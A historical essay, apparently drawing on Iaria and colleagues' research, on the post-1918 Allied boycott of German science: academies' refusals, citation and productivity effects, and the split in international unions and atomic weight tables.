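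The academies' official objections were mostly about organisation. The academies covered both the sciences and the humanities, which the Allies had split between the IRC and a separate International Union of Academies. The Vienna academy also objected that the IRC gave countries votes according to population, which it thought made the IRC a body of states rather than scholars. The cartel wanted to go back to the pre-war International Association of Academies, which the Germans had dominated.

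The old Association's survival is unlikely to have been the cartel's main concern. In October 1919 the cartel declared the Association "destroyed". The Berlin academy then polled other academies. Stockholm and Helsinki thought the Association still existed, Amsterdam and Copenhagen thought it did not, and Budapest was evasive. In 1921 the cartel unanimously sided with Stockholm and Helsinki. Two years later it noted that the Association's survival might one day be useful as a legal basis.

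Flachowsky gives more weight to honour in *Europäische Großraumwissenschaft unter deutscher Hegemonie*, a study of German plans for international science in the Second World War. The Allies had accused German scholars collectively of breaking the rules of the scholarly community, and the scholars treated this quarrel as part of the larger one over who had caused the war. They would cooperate only if the Allies gave up what Germans called the "war-guilt lie". Schroeder-Gudehus adds that many Germans saw science as the defeated nation's last source of power, so any concession looked like a further defeat.

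By 1926, each side was waiting for the other to apologise. The Dutch academy, which had done as much as any to get the Germans readmitted, told Berlin on 14 June that the cartel's latest resolutions had disappointed it. The Dutch wrote that some German wishes might be met, but demands that people retract their statements were impossible, and they had always opposed such demands from either side. They would still do everything they could in Brussels to open the IRC, and Germany and Austria would then have to decide whether to join.

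### Refusing the invitation

The IRC issued its invitation two weeks later, and the cartel discussed it in Munich on 28 November. Several delegates called the IRC a political body whose reputation was fading. They pointed out that Germans were already taking part as equals at international congresses, such as the astronomers' congress in Copenhagen that year, and that the academies and universities had pledged not to join any politicised organisation. The delegates agreed that immediate entry was impossible, but they did not rule out further talks and offered to work together on particular projects. They also blamed the French, who had called off preliminary talks between the two sides.

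The delegates' argument about the congresses had merit. So many organisers had stopped barring Germans that an academy could refuse to join the IRC with almost no harm to its members' research. This had made the ban pointless for the Allies, and it also meant the Germans had little to gain from readmission.

The German government wanted the academies to accept. Early in 1926 Einstein told Paul Painlevé, a French mathematician and politician, that Berlin favoured renewed ties but had to move carefully to avoid alarming conservative scholars, according to the *Introduction to Volume 15* of his papers. Like Einstein, the government failed to persuade the academies. Flachowsky attributes their refusal to hostility to the new republic, a stance that undercut the foreign minister Gustav Stresemann's attempt to bring Germany closer to the West. The academies exchanged drafts of a reply in December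 1926, left the invitation unanswered for years and shelved the matter in 1929. Germany did not join the IRC or its successor until after the Second World War.

The Austrians missed opportunities because of this solidarity. The International Union of Academies invited the Vienna academy to join in 1922 and 1923, through the Dutch, and in 1926 the Austrian government asked the academy for its view on the IRC, but each time the academy would not act without the German academies.

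Individual scientists were much more willing to return than the academies. From 1928 German scientists and scientific societies began to join the work of particular unions, bypassing the academies. Mathematicians were similarly divided that year. Ludwig Bieberbach and Erhard Schmidt had bitterly opposed the Allied boycott, yet they stayed away from the Bologna congress, which was open to Germans. Siegmund-Schultze writes that they objected to parts of the programme, such as an excursion to Riva del Garda, in territory that Italy had taken from Austria in 1919. He finds that such resistance was quite common in the late 1920s. Even so, Germany sent the largest foreign delegation to Bologna.

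### Ties with Soviet science

The German academies' most important alternative partner was the Russian academy in Petrograd, renamed Leningrad in 1924. It had never expelled its German members, who numbered 54 in 1914. It proposed renewing contact in 1922, the year Germany and Soviet Russia restored relations through the Treaty of Rapallo. In September 1925 Max Planck helped lead a Berlin delegation to the Russian academy's bicentenary. Counts of the foreign guests range from 98 to 150, and Grau estimates that a quarter were German.

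That winter Vladimir Steklov, the Russian academy's vice-president, came to Berlin and argued warmly for reviving the old International Association. The Germans proposed that the German, Austrian, Hungarian and Russian academies write jointly to all the former members. On 2 January 1926 the Russians unanimously approved the aim but objected to the method, because a letter from Russia and the former Central Powers would look political. They wanted the academies in Rome, Washington and perhaps Amsterdam to sign as well. The Germans agreed, as long as the Russians asked them.

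One member of the Berlin academy, Gustav Roethe, thought the edition of Johannes Kepler's works under way in Munich would make a good advertisement for the plan. Most of Kepler's papers were in the Russian observatory at Pulkovo, so the Germans needed Russian help anyway. The theologian Adolf von Harnack doubted that going through the Russians would achieve anything, and he was right. Steklov died at the end of May, and a month later the IRC lifted its ban.

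The boycott probably made the Russian academy more attractive to the Germans, but the two governments were also drawing together, and the Russians had their own reasons for wanting foreign contacts. Still, the excluded scientists could find partners elsewhere. They put years of effort into a rival organisation, which failed because it needed the support of academies that already belonged to the Allied one.

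### Was the nationalism there already?

German scientists' nationalism predated the boycott. On 7 September 1914, 31 German professors publicly renounced their British honours. Early in 1915 the physicist Wilhelm Wien got several prominent colleagues to sign an appeal telling German-speaking physicists not to cite more English work than German. Wolff (2001), in *Physiker im „Krieg der Geister“*, finds that Wien also wanted to mobilise physicists against the influence of their mostly more liberal colleagues in Berlin, and that the split outlasted the war. In June 1915, 352 university teachers signed an address calling for large annexations. A more moderate address the next month attracted only 141 signatures in total, according to 1914-1918-online's *Making Sense of the War (Germany)* (2014).

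All of this happened before the Allies excluded German science as a whole, and inclusion would not have made Wien friendly to England. He had belonged to a very open scientific world before 1914, with money from Solvay's Belgian foundation, and it had not restrained him. His case counts against the idea that contact alone spreads norms.

But there is evidence that exclusion made matters worse, and the best of it dates from the war. By the end of 1915 the French academies had expelled 17 of their 45 German members. When the German academies discussed reprisals in May 1915, they recorded that Berlin was thinking only of Paris, not St Petersburg or London. Germany was at war with all three, and German anger was fiercest against England, so London would have been the obvious target if general nationalism had been driving the academies. Instead they singled out the one capital whose academies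 had expelled Germans. Göttingen was an exception, since it expelled Arthur Schuster although the Royal Society had expelled nobody. Grau also thinks the French expulsions must have driven like-minded Germans to unite with the expelled members.

Landau's letter supports the same conclusion for the years after 1919, because he changed his behaviour and gave the exclusion as his reason. But he was only one man, and it is much harder to say why the Berlin academy went from putting off reprisals in 1915 to the counter-boycott of 1919. Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles a month before the Allies founded the IRC, and Germans hated the treaty above all for its clause on responsibility for the war. The academies' demand about war guilt would have made sense even without a boycott. Every group of German scientists subject to the treaty was also excluded, so nobody can fully separate the effects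 of the two.

The International Union of Academies provides a partial comparison with the IRC, because its statutes never contained an exclusion clause. The Germans still refused its advances for years, so the clause was not the only obstacle. But they disliked the Union less than the IRC. In December 1926 the Göttingen academy wanted to send the Union a warmer reply, and the German academies joined it in 1935, after it had changed its statutes to suit them. The exclusion clause seems to have added to a more general resentment.

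Hitler was in power when the German academies joined the Union in 1935, and joining did not mean that they had accepted the Allies' view of 1914. The historian Karl Brandi, one of their two representatives, was pleased in 1938 that the Union's work seemed to be helping Germany's standing in the world.

Exclusion probably created few nationalists but weakened their opponents. Einstein gave up his place at the 1924 Solvay Conference out of loyalty to colleagues whose politics he disliked, and Landau stopped sending his work to all but one of his French correspondents. Those who wanted a united front against the Allies could point to a real injustice, and they did so for a long time. Karl Kerkhof, whose figures document the boycott's decline, had been urging German officials to oppose the Allied scientific bodies since 1919. In November 1940, with France defeated and Brussels occupied, he published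 an article denouncing their "cultural imperialism", while the German education ministry planned a new scientific order for Europe under German leadership. A regime that meant to run Europe's economy would have wanted to run its science anyway, but the boycott gave it a justification.

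## What did the boycott do to research in Germany and abroad?

By 1926 German scientists were already back at many congresses, so their academies could turn down the IRC's invitation and lose little. The years of separation may still have harmed research. The best evidence comes from Iaria and colleagues, who followed thousands of scientists on both sides from 1905 to 1930. They found that scientists lost touch with recent work from the other side after 1914, and that those who had depended on it most went on to publish less. Most of the damage began during the war, and it is much harder to say how much the boycott added.

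### German journals at Harvard

Iaria and colleagues measured how long four European journals took to reach Harvard by comparing their publication dates with the library's arrival stamps, for seven years between 1910 and 1927. Before the war, the German chemistry journal *Zeitschrift für Analytische Chemie* took about 26 days to arrive. In 1917 it took about 500. The delay was still close to 150 days in 1919 and about 100 days between 1921 and 1923, and by 1927 it was almost back to its pre-war length. Delays for the *Annalen der Physik*, which published Einstein's 1905 papers, followed a similar course.

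Part of the delay came from general disruption, since Allied journals were late too. The French academy's *Comptes Rendus* took 21 days to arrive before the war and 57 in 1919, and the British journal *Nature* took 10 days before the war and 27 during it. But the *Comptes Rendus* returned to normal after 1921, while the German chemistry journal still took more than three months. Problems at the German publishers explain little of the wartime delay, because the *Annalen* reached the university library in Heidelberg far sooner than it reached Harvard.

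Most American scientists probably waited longer than those at Harvard, which had one of the best-funded university libraries in the world. Still, although a 100-day wait could make a scientist lose a race to publish, it would not keep anyone ignorant of a result for years. If Allied scientists in the 1920s overlooked important German work for years, late journals were not the only reason.

### Whose work did scientists cite?

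To find out what research scientists were using, Iaria and colleagues collected the papers that 160 leading journals published between 1900 and 1930, along with their references. Most journals of the time did not print authors' affiliations, so the economists digitised two editions of *Minerva*, a handbook of the world's university professors, and matched the names to the papers. They limited the study to medicine, biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics.

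For each paper, they took the references to work from the previous five years and sorted them by where the cited authors worked: at home, in a friendly foreign country, or outside the camp. For example, an American paper that cites four recent papers, two American, one British and one German, has shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The last group includes neutral countries, but the pattern is similar when they count only enemy countries.

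Each paper provides little data. On average, only 2.6 of a paper's 17.6 references are recent, come from one of the 160 journals, and have both a known country and a known citation count. The method's strength comes from the number of papers (35,126 from Allied and Central countries) and from comparing shares within each paper, which removes any difference between fields, countries or authors in how much they cite overall.

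The published estimates measure how far the share of references to outside work fell *relative to* the share of references to work from home. Because each paper's three shares add up to one, the share of references to outside work can be calculated from these estimates.

| Period | Change in outside share relative to home share | Implied share of recent references to outside work |
|---|---|---|
| Before the war | (baseline) | about 26 per cent |
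| War | −0.22 | about 14 per cent |
| Boycott | −0.25 | about 12 per cent |
| After the boycott, to 1930 | −0.19 | about 14 per cent |

Iaria and colleagues describe the average change after 1914, also −0.22, as a decline of about 85 per cent, but scientists still cited the other side about half as much as before. The estimated decline is larger because it counts a switch from one side's papers to the other's twice. When an American chemist cites an American paper in place of a German one, the outside share falls and the home share rises. This is also how the estimated decline for the top 1 per cent of research can be 131 per cent.

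When American scientists cited less German work, nearly all the lost references went to other American work rather than to British or French work. The share going to friendly foreign countries rose by no more than about three percentage points in any period.

Evidence from paper titles supports the same conclusion. The economists used latent semantic analysis to measure how similar titles were. The technique learns from a large collection of texts which words tend to appear in the same contexts, so it can recognise that a title containing "manifold" is close to one containing "topology" even if they share no words. For each paper, the economists found the most similar recent title from its home country, from friendly countries and from outside the camp.

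Compared with papers' similarity to titles from their own country, their similarity to titles from outside their camp fell by 0.46 standard deviations during the war, 0.53 during the boycott and 0.43 afterwards. A standard deviation here measures how much similarity typically varies from one title comparison to another. Similarity to titles from friendly countries did not change significantly. Leaving out chemistry, the science most involved in weapons work, hardly changed the result, so military research probably did not cause the two camps' research to diverge.

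Divergence is not always bad for science, since two communities that rarely read each other might try a wider range of approaches than one would. To judge whether it did harm, we need to know whether the separated scientists did less or worse research.

### Ignorance or spite?

Citations might have fallen because scientists read the other side's papers but refused to cite them. Wilhelm Wien's wartime appeal about citing English work showed that some wanted to withhold citations. If that was the main reason for the fall, scientists lost very little knowledge.

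Iaria and colleagues tested whether scientists refused to cite enemies out of spite by looking at research published before the war, since a spiteful scientist would presumably have stopped citing enemies' older papers too. They took nine overlapping three-year groups of papers, from 1903–1905 to 1911–1913, and tracked who cited them up to 1930. Citations to foreign work did not fall after 1914 in any group. In most groups they rose relative to citations to home research, because good work takes time to become known abroad and weaker papers from home are forgotten.

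Spite should have been strongest in chemistry, because work on poison gas had made chemists the most resented scientists, but leaving them out of the main analysis made little difference. In neutral countries, where scientists had less reason for spite and easier access to both sides, citations to work from the warring countries did not fall significantly.

These tests are good evidence that ignorance mattered more than spite, but they can't rule spite out, because some pre-war discoveries were hard to avoid citing. A French physicist working on X-rays could easily have left out a German rival's 1921 paper from spite while still citing Röntgen.

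Resentment could also keep researchers from learning about each other's work. Edmund Landau stopped sending his papers to most of his French colleagues, so they had one less way of hearing about his results. A French mathematician who failed to cite Landau in 1923 might not have known the result, partly because of that resentment. The boycott could have had the same effect on a larger scale, because it kept researchers from meeting people who would have told them what to read.

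### Did scientists publish less?

Iaria and colleagues then tested whether losing foreign knowledge led to less research. The war had disrupted everybody's work, so a general fall in output would not answer the question. They therefore compared scientists who had relied on frontier research from outside their camp with those who had relied on frontier research from home. Frontier research meant the top 1, 3 or 5 per cent of papers in a field, ranked by citations to date. If access to foreign work mattered, output should have fallen most among the scientists who had used it most.

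They studied 8,734 scientists who held a university post by 1914 and published at least one paper in the journals between 1905 and 1930. With one record for each scientist in each of the 26 years, this gave 227,084 observations. The regression, slightly simplified, is:

$$Y_{ift} = \beta_1\,(\mathrm{OUT}_f \times \mathrm{Post}_t) + \beta_2\,(\mathrm{IN}_f \times \mathrm{Post}_t) + s_i + y_t + \theta X_{ift} + \varepsilon_{ift}$$

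Here $Y$ is the number of papers that scientist $i$ published in year $t$, in standard deviations for the field, and $f$ is a field in a particular country, such as American biochemistry. $\mathrm{OUT}$ is the share of that group's pre-war references that went to frontier research from outside the camp, and $\mathrm{IN}$ is the share that went to frontier research from friendly foreign countries. $\mathrm{Post}$ is 1 after 1914 and 0 before. $s_i$ accounts for each scientist's usual level of output, and $y_t$ for whatever affected all scientists in a given year. $X$ covers the stage of a scientist's career and reliance on less cited research, and $\varepsilon$ is what remains unexplained.

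The important coefficient is $\beta_1$, which measures how much more output fell after 1914 for scientists who had relied on the outside frontier than for those who had relied on the home frontier. For the top 1 per cent of research, the estimate is −1.73, meaning that output would fall by 1.73 standard deviations more for a scientist who had taken *every* reference from the outside frontier than for one who had taken every reference from the home frontier. No real group was like that, so the estimate is more informative when applied to an actual case.

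#### American biochemists and biologists

Before the war, Germany led the world in biochemistry, and the field was not yet well developed in America. Of the frontier research that American biochemists cited, 56 per cent was American, 12 per cent came from friendly countries and 32 per cent came from outside the Allied camp, mostly from Germany. American biologists relied much less on Germany. Of the frontier research they cited, 67 per cent was American, 27 per cent came from friendly countries and only 6 per cent came from outside the camp.

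After 1914 the biochemists published an estimated 0.1 standard deviations fewer papers a year than the biologists. Dividing 0.1 by 1.73 gives roughly 0.06, so the whole effect comes from about six more references in every hundred going to the outside frontier. The top 1 per cent of papers make up only a small part of any scientist's references.

Biochemists each lost 0.15 papers a year, or 33 per cent, which amounts to one paper every six or seven years. Italian physicists, who relied on outside research more than almost any other group, lost an estimated 0.28 papers a year, or 55 per cent, compared with a group that had cited only frontier research from home.

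The 33 per cent is a gap between American biochemists and biologists, so it does not mean that American biochemistry shrank by a third. The calculation removes anything that reduced both groups' output equally, so it could miss a large loss they shared. It would also overstate biochemists' loss if the war had helped biologists.

#### Better papers and better scientists

Losing access to the very best research did the most harm per reference. Iaria and colleagues estimate the effect at −1.73 when they define the frontier as the top 1 per cent of research, −0.78 for the top 3 per cent and −0.38 for the top 5 per cent.

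The quality of research also fell. One measure of quality uses every nomination for a science Nobel Prize between 1905 and 1945, and treats each nominee's most cited paper before the last nomination as the work that deserved it. The yearly chance of publishing such a paper fell by 0.001 in groups like American biochemistry, compared with groups like American biology. That was nearly all of the pre-war chance, which was also only 0.001. The result rests on just 234 nominees, so its exact size is uncertain.

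Another measure is how many new words a scientist introduced in paper titles. "Isotope", "hormone" and "superconductor" all entered the journals in these years. Groups like American biochemistry introduced 0.07 standard deviations fewer new words than groups like American biology, and their new words appeared 0.05 standard deviations less often in American patents 15 to 30 years later. Some new words became important in industry. An American physicist introduced "magnetron" to the journals in 1923, and it later appeared more than 9,500 times in patents because magnetrons made much better radar possible.

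Scientists who had published more than the median before the war lost 5 to 15 times as much output as the rest, but the less productive scientists lost a larger share of their prewar output. The larger absolute losses matter most for science as a whole because productive scientists write most of the papers.

#### Could the war explain it?

The war could have hurt biochemists more than biologists for reasons unrelated to German journals. Iaria and colleagues checked for this in several ways. They controlled for fighting on a country's own territory and for its war deaths. They matched more than 6,500 obituaries to their sample and found that scientists who had relied on foreign research were not more likely to die. They also dropped chemists, and counted only papers in journals from a scientist's own camp, in case editors on the other side had rejected papers. The estimate for the top 1 per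 cent stayed between about −1.5 and −2.0.

American data provide another check, since no battles took place there. Output in American fields that relied on outside research was rising relative to other American fields before the war, then dropped sharply after 1914. This break in the trend falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.055), and the analysis covers only 11 fields.

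The comparison with friendly countries gives weaker evidence. If losing *enemy* research was the problem, scientists who had relied on it should have lost clearly more than those who had relied on research from friendly foreign countries. In the main estimate, they lost about twice as much, but the difference isn't statistically significant. A gap this large would appear in about 14 per cent of samples even if there were no real difference. For the top 3 and 5 per cent of research, the gap is significant in the strictest version of the analysis but not in the standard one. Some of the loss may therefore have come from slow ships, lost mail and cancelled visits, which disrupted contact with friendly countries as well as enemy ones, rather than from political hostility.

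### How did German science fare in the 1920s?

These productivity estimates combine scientists from both camps, so they do not measure how Germany did on its own. Germany's top scientists did extraordinarily well. In 1925, while the IRC's ban was still in force, Werner Heisenberg, Max Born and Pascual Jordan at Göttingen worked out the first complete version of quantum mechanics, the theory of how matter behaves at the scale of atoms. Erwin Schrödinger, an Austrian in Zurich, produced a second version the following year and soon moved to Berlin.

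Germans kept winning Nobel Prizes too. Nine of the 25 scientists who won the physics and chemistry prizes for 1919 to 1930 worked in Germany, or 36 per cent, compared with more than 40 per cent before the war. These prizes are weak evidence of the boycott's effect because they mostly rewarded older work. Einstein received the 1921 prize for work published in 1905, and James Franck and Gustav Hertz received the 1925 prize for experiments published in 1914. *International Knowledge Flows* (Iaria and Waldinger, 2015), an early draft of the later study, puts the average wait at about 13 years. The physicists who created quantum mechanics also had to wait. Heisenberg received the 1932 prize, Schrödinger the 1933 prize and Born the 1954 prize.

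The boycott did not cut German physicists off from the ideas they needed. Bohr came from neutral Denmark to lecture at Göttingen in 1922, and Heisenberg, Born, Franck and Wolfgang Pauli attended. Heisenberg later held a joint appointment at Göttingen and Copenhagen. Ideas also came from Allied countries. The French physicist Paul Langevin sent Einstein a copy of Louis de Broglie's Paris thesis, and Schrödinger learned of de Broglie's work through Einstein and built on it. Arnold Sommerfeld spent the winter of 1922 to 1923 as a visiting professor at the University of Wisconsin, where he heard about Arthur Compton's X-ray experiments before Compton's main paper appeared.

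German physicists also had less to lose from isolation than most scientists. Scientists in large countries mainly cited research from home, and German physicists, chemists and biochemists were among those who did so most. The reasoning of Iaria and colleagues implies that these fields should have suffered less from isolation than Italian physics did. Theoretical physics was also cheap and its community was small, so a few letters and visits could keep a researcher up to date. A German professor of medicine who needed new instruments and a full library of foreign journals was in a much worse position, so quantum mechanics is a poor guide to how he fared.

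The biggest problem for German researchers may have been money. Inflation ruined the mark after the war, and by November 1923 one American dollar cost 4.2 trillion marks. Universities could hardly plan a budget, and many libraries could not afford foreign journals priced in pounds or dollars. In October 1920 the German academies, universities and research institutes set up the Notgemeinschaft der Deutschen Wissenschaft, or Emergency Association of German Science, to keep research going. Fritz Haber was one of its founders, and Friedrich Schmidt-Ott, a former Prussian minister of culture, ran it. It paid for equipment, foreign publications and the printing of scientific work. Most of its money came from the German government, but foreign donors, including the Rockefeller Foundation and General Electric, also contributed. American money therefore helped support German research while the International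 Research Council, which the American academy had helped to create, was excluding German researchers.

Poverty and exclusion came at the same time, and both would have made German scientists less familiar with foreign work. A German chemist in 1922 might not have read an American paper because his library had lost its exchange agreement with an American library, or because it could not pay for the journal.

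After 1914, scientists in neutral countries cited less work from the Central Powers and more from the Allies, relative to work from their own countries. But this shift disappears when the calculation allows for trends over the whole period, so it may have been a gradual move towards Allied science that the war and the boycott did not cause.

### How much of the damage came from the boycott?

This question cannot be answered from the productivity estimates, because they treat all the years after 1914 as a single period. The yearly figures in the study's appendix give a rough idea of the timing. On the same scale as the −1.73 above, the average loss for scientists who had relied on the outside frontier was about 2.3 standard deviations in the war years, 1.3 from 1919 to 1925 and 1.7 from 1927 to 1930. The yearly figures are too imprecise to make much of the larger loss after 1926, but output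 did not recover when the boycott ended. Either the separation did lasting harm, perhaps because scientists had lost contacts they could not easily replace, or something else was holding these fields back.

The citation figures separate the war, the boycott and the years that followed, but not cleanly. They count references to work from the previous five years, so the figure for 1919 covers work from 1915 to 1919, nearly all of it from wartime. The five-year window falls entirely after the war only from 1923. Comparing 1925 with 1930 avoids this problem, because the 1925 window covers 1921 to 1925, when the boycott was in force, and the 1930 window covers 1926 to 1930, when it was ending or over. The share of references to outside work was 0.54 below the home share in 1925 and 0.55 below it in 1930, compared with about 0.35 before the war. On this evidence, lifting the boycott did not narrow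 the gap.

But the home share could also have risen because there was more home research to cite. American science was growing quickly, so an American chemist in 1930 had far more American papers to choose from than in 1910. In their draft, Iaria and Waldinger adjusted for the number of papers each camp had published. They also split the boycott into early and late years and reported how much the bias against the other camp's work had grown since before the war.

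| Papers by | War | 1919 to 1921 | 1922 to 1925 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allied scientists | up 30 per cent | up 78 per cent | up 50 per cent |
| Central scientists | no significant change | up 141 per cent | up 47 per cent |

The best evidence that the boycott had an effect of its own is the timing of the bias. In 1922 to 1925, several years after the war ended, the bias was still about 50% larger than before the war. It faded at about the same time as the boycott, and after the boycott ended it returned to about its pre-war level in both camps. Inflation cannot explain this pattern on the Allied side, since Britain and America had nothing like Germany's currency collapse.

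The draft draws on only 5,200 Allied papers and 3,940 Central ones, and the published study replaced its measures. The two versions also differ on which side lost more. In the draft, the bias grew most among Central scientists just after the war, while in the published study, citations fell somewhat more for Allied scientists. In both, Central scientists did not significantly turn away from outside work until the boycott years, as one would expect if exclusion was the main cause. But the German inflation came in the same years and may also explain the change.

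Iaria and Waldinger found that Allied scientists were slow to cite German work from the early boycott years but had caught up by the early 1930s. German and Austrian scientists never fully caught up, and some Allied research from 1919 to 1921 seems never to have reached them. The draft also reports that few future Nobel laureates did their prize-winning work between 1914 and 1922, and that this slump lasted longer than the one around the Second World War. The comparison is weak because governments put far more money into science after 1945 than after 1918, and because the counts are so small that a few laureates more or less would change the result.

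The boycott mainly kept people from meeting, which might have done more harm than late journals. In a summary for VoxEU, a website where economists write about their research, the economists argue that it takes skill to tell which new papers are at the frontier, and that scientists find this hard to learn without guidance from leaders in their field. Face-to-face contact is especially good for such guidance. This would help explain how American scientists could receive German journals within a few months and still miss what was important in them. But the claim comes from other research, and the data from 1914 to 1930 do not show whether scientists who attended congresses with Germans cited more German work than those who did not.

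The boycott probably reduced what each side knew of the other's work in the early 1920s, adding to a larger loss caused by the war. It may well have reduced the amount of research too, but nobody has measured that effect separately from the war's. There is no sign that the boycott held back the best German physicists. For the Allied scientists who had wanted to end German dominance, this was a poor result, because their own side lost out as well. Iaria and colleagues illustrate the losses with American biochemists and Italian physicists, both from countries that had helped to found the IRC.

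## What happened to the international unions and the standards they shared?

Chemists can do good work without reading everything their foreign rivals publish, but tables of constants are much less useful if countries use different ones. The unions under the IRC took over several such tables and services. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be testing methods that experts in rival states all accept.

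| Union | What it replaced | When Germany joined | How it fared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | German-based society (1863) and solar research union (1904) | 1951 | Soon the leading body in its field |
| Geodesy and geophysics | Associations for geodesy (1886) and seismology (1903) | Not before 1931 | Widened to seven branches of earth science |
| Chemistry | Association of chemical societies (1911) | About 1930 | Lasted, but atomic weights split for 14 years |
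| Mathematics | No earlier union | After the Second World War | Suspended around 1932 |
| Physics | No earlier union | Not before the Second World War | Mostly dormant until then |

### Comets by telegram

An astronomer who finds a comet needs others to measure its position within days, so they can work out its orbit before they lose it. From 1884 a central bureau in Kiel spread news of such discoveries. Rebsdorf, in writing about Elis Strömgren, the Copenhagen astronomer who later managed the bureau, says the Astronomische Gesellschaft, the German-based international society, founded it. The service moved to Copenhagen during the war, and the observatory there announced discoveries on printed postcards. Germany lost the bureau because of the war, several years before the boycott.

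The boycott might still have split the service. In 1920 the new astronomy union opened a bureau at Uccle, on the edge of Brussels, but gave it up after two years and adopted the Copenhagen one, according to the history published by the service, now called the Central Bureau for Astronomical Telegrams.

The Central Bureau for Astronomical Telegrams' *IAUC 2* (1922), the second circular that Copenhagen issued for the union, is in French and gives positions for a comet that Walter Baade had just discovered in Hamburg. Observers in Copenhagen and Uccle, Belgium, measured it within 45 minutes of each other on 23 October 1922. The IRC had refused to admit Germany three months earlier, and the union could not have accepted it as a member. Even so, a Belgian observatory was following a German's comet, and the Allied union was publishing the results.

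The International Astronomical Union (IAU) lists its first members as Belgium, Canada, France, Italy, Britain, Greece, Japan and the United States. The union took over a bureau in Paris that coordinated timekeeping. MacTutor's *The International Astronomical Union* puts the membership at 31 countries by 1949 and notes that German and Austrian astronomers regularly attended meetings although their countries had not joined. Some of them also worked on the union's commissions.

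The exclusion took up a lot of the union's attention. Baneke, Andersen and Madsen point out in *Serving astronomy the aim of the IAU* that membership is the dominant theme of the first two decades in the standard history of the union. A 1931 change in the union's statutes finally allowed Germany to join, but the Germans could not find the money.

The geodesy and geophysics union was more ambitious than the bodies it replaced. Reinbothe lists its seven sections as geodesy (measuring the shape of the Earth), seismology, meteorology, magnetism and electricity, oceanography, volcanology and hydrology. It held its 1927 general assembly in Prague, where 18 Czechoslovak experts took part. Surveys and earthquake records depend on stations in many countries, so Germany's absence ought to have hurt this union more than most, but whether it did is much less clear than in chemistry.

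### Two tables of atomic weights

An atomic weight is the average mass of an element's atoms compared with a fixed standard. Chemists use it to turn the results of an analysis into quantities. By the 1890s they were using so many different values that buyers and sellers could disagree about how much of a substance a shipment contained. *Atomic Weights and the International Committee* (Holden, 2004) describes how chemists solved this problem, then lost the solution for over a decade.

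The German Chemical Society took the initiative in March 1899, when one of its committees invited chemists' organisations abroad to appoint delegates, and 57 chemists became members of an international body. They did everything by letter, which was slow with 57 people, so they elected a committee of three: Frank Clarke from the United States, Edward Thorpe from Britain and Karl Seubert from Germany. A French member joined in 1903, and Wilhelm Ostwald of Leipzig replaced Seubert in 1906.

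The committee also had to choose a scale. Ostwald wanted to fix oxygen at 16, because laboratories determined nearly every atomic weight by comparison with oxygen, directly or indirectly. Clarke preferred to fix hydrogen at 1, which teachers found easier to explain. The committee printed both sets of numbers for several years, then polled the larger body and adopted the oxygen scale alone in 1906.

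#### The split

The war broke up the committee. The French member is missing from its 1915 report and Ostwald from the next one, according to the publication list of CIAAW, the committee's present-day successor. No report included both a French and a German name again until 1931. Holden dates the end of correspondence with Ostwald to 1916. In September 1918 the American Chemical Society expelled Ostwald, an honorary member, and backdated the expulsion to 1 August 1914.

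The boycott then prevented the chemists from repairing the break. In June 1920 the chemistry union met in Rome and asked the committee's remaining members, Clarke, Thorpe and Georges Urbain of Paris, to carry on. It turned down Philippe Guye of Geneva because Switzerland, a neutral country, had not adhered to the IRC's statutes. Under those rules there was no chance of admitting a German. A year later the union reorganised the committee along lines that Guye had proposed, and he became a member.

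The Germans no longer considered the committee international and set up their own commission, with Ostwald as chairman. The other members were Max Bodenstein, Otto Hahn, Otto Hönigschmid and Richard Meyer. Meyer summarised their first report for Chemisches Zentralblatt (1921), a German journal of abstracts. The commission had gone through the research published since 1916 and revised the last table that Ostwald had signed. Some of its changes, with today's values for comparison, were:

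| Element | Shared table, 1916 | German table, 1921 | Change | Modern value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scandium | 44.1 | 45.10 | +2.3% | 44.96 |
| Boron | 11.0 | 10.90 | −0.9% | 10.81 |
| Thulium | 168.5 | 169.4 | +0.5% | 168.93 |
| Bismuth | 208.0 | 209.0 | +0.5% | 208.98 |
| Thorium | 232.4 | 232.1 | −0.1% | 232.04 |
| Carbon | 12.005 | 12.00 | −0.04% | 12.011 |

Four of the five largest changes brought the value closer to the modern one, so the excluded chemists were doing sound work. The table does not show how far apart the German and Allied values were in 1921. After 1916, the Allied committee had also published tables in 1919, 1920 and 1921, and it had probably made some of the same corrections.

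The German commission also rounded the atomic weights of barium, cadmium, caesium, lead, rubidium and strontium from two decimals to one. Chemists had determined these weights by way of silver, whose own value was uncertain by about one part in 10,000, so two decimals implied more accuracy than the weights had. Before the war, Ostwald would have had to persuade Clarke, Thorpe and Urbain of this by letter, but now the Germans made the change without them.

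The Allied and German tables of atomic weights could have diverged much further. In Rome in 1920, somebody proposed returning to the hydrogen scale. Hydrogen is about 1.008 on the oxygen scale, so the change would have lowered every number in the Allied table by about 0.8 per cent, with oxygen becoming 15.87. The Germans kept oxygen at 16. The proposal failed, and the two tables stayed on the same scale.

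#### Doing the same work twice

Both committees had to account for the discovery that many elements are mixtures of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different masses. In June 1921 the chemistry union asked its committee to prepare a table of isotopes, which appeared in 1923. The German commission published one in September 1921. Some of the German figures came from canal-ray analysis, which sorts beams of charged atoms by mass. The leading expert on this method, Francis Aston of Cambridge, sat on the Allied committee. The Germans could use his method and results from the journals, but they could not work with him to agree on one table.

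The Germans also published more regularly. They issued a report every year, while the international committee published only one completely revised table of atomic weights between 1922 and 1930, in 1925. Holden, a former chair of the commission, records that by 1928 it was facing criticism for not publishing an annual table. Another former chair, de Laeter, writes in *History of the CIAAW in the Service of Chemistry* that the commission "flourished" after the war. It had distinguished members, including the Nobel laureates Aston, Frederick Soddy and Theodore Richards, but the publication list supports Holden's account.

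The boycott was probably only part of the reason. The committee had taken on isotopes and radioactive elements as well as atomic weights, and it lost Guye in 1922 and Richards in 1928. Another proposal at Rome was to revise the values only every ten years, though Holden considers it a coincidence that the committee came close to doing so. A separate national table was also not always a response to exclusion. In 1923 the committee asked every member country to set up a national committee, and Switzerland, Spain and Britain each produced a report. Aston, Briscoe and colleagues produced *Revised table of atomic weights for 1929* for the British Chemical Society, although Aston belonged to the international committee, whose last table was by then four years old.

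#### Back to one table

In 1928 Urbain proposed dividing the committee into three, partly to work with the Germans. The new atomic weights committee of 1930 had five members: Gregory Baxter of Harvard as president, Marie Curie and Paul Lebeau of Paris, and Hönigschmid and Meyer from the German commission. The union asked the national committees to stop publishing their own tables, and the five issued their first joint report in 1931.

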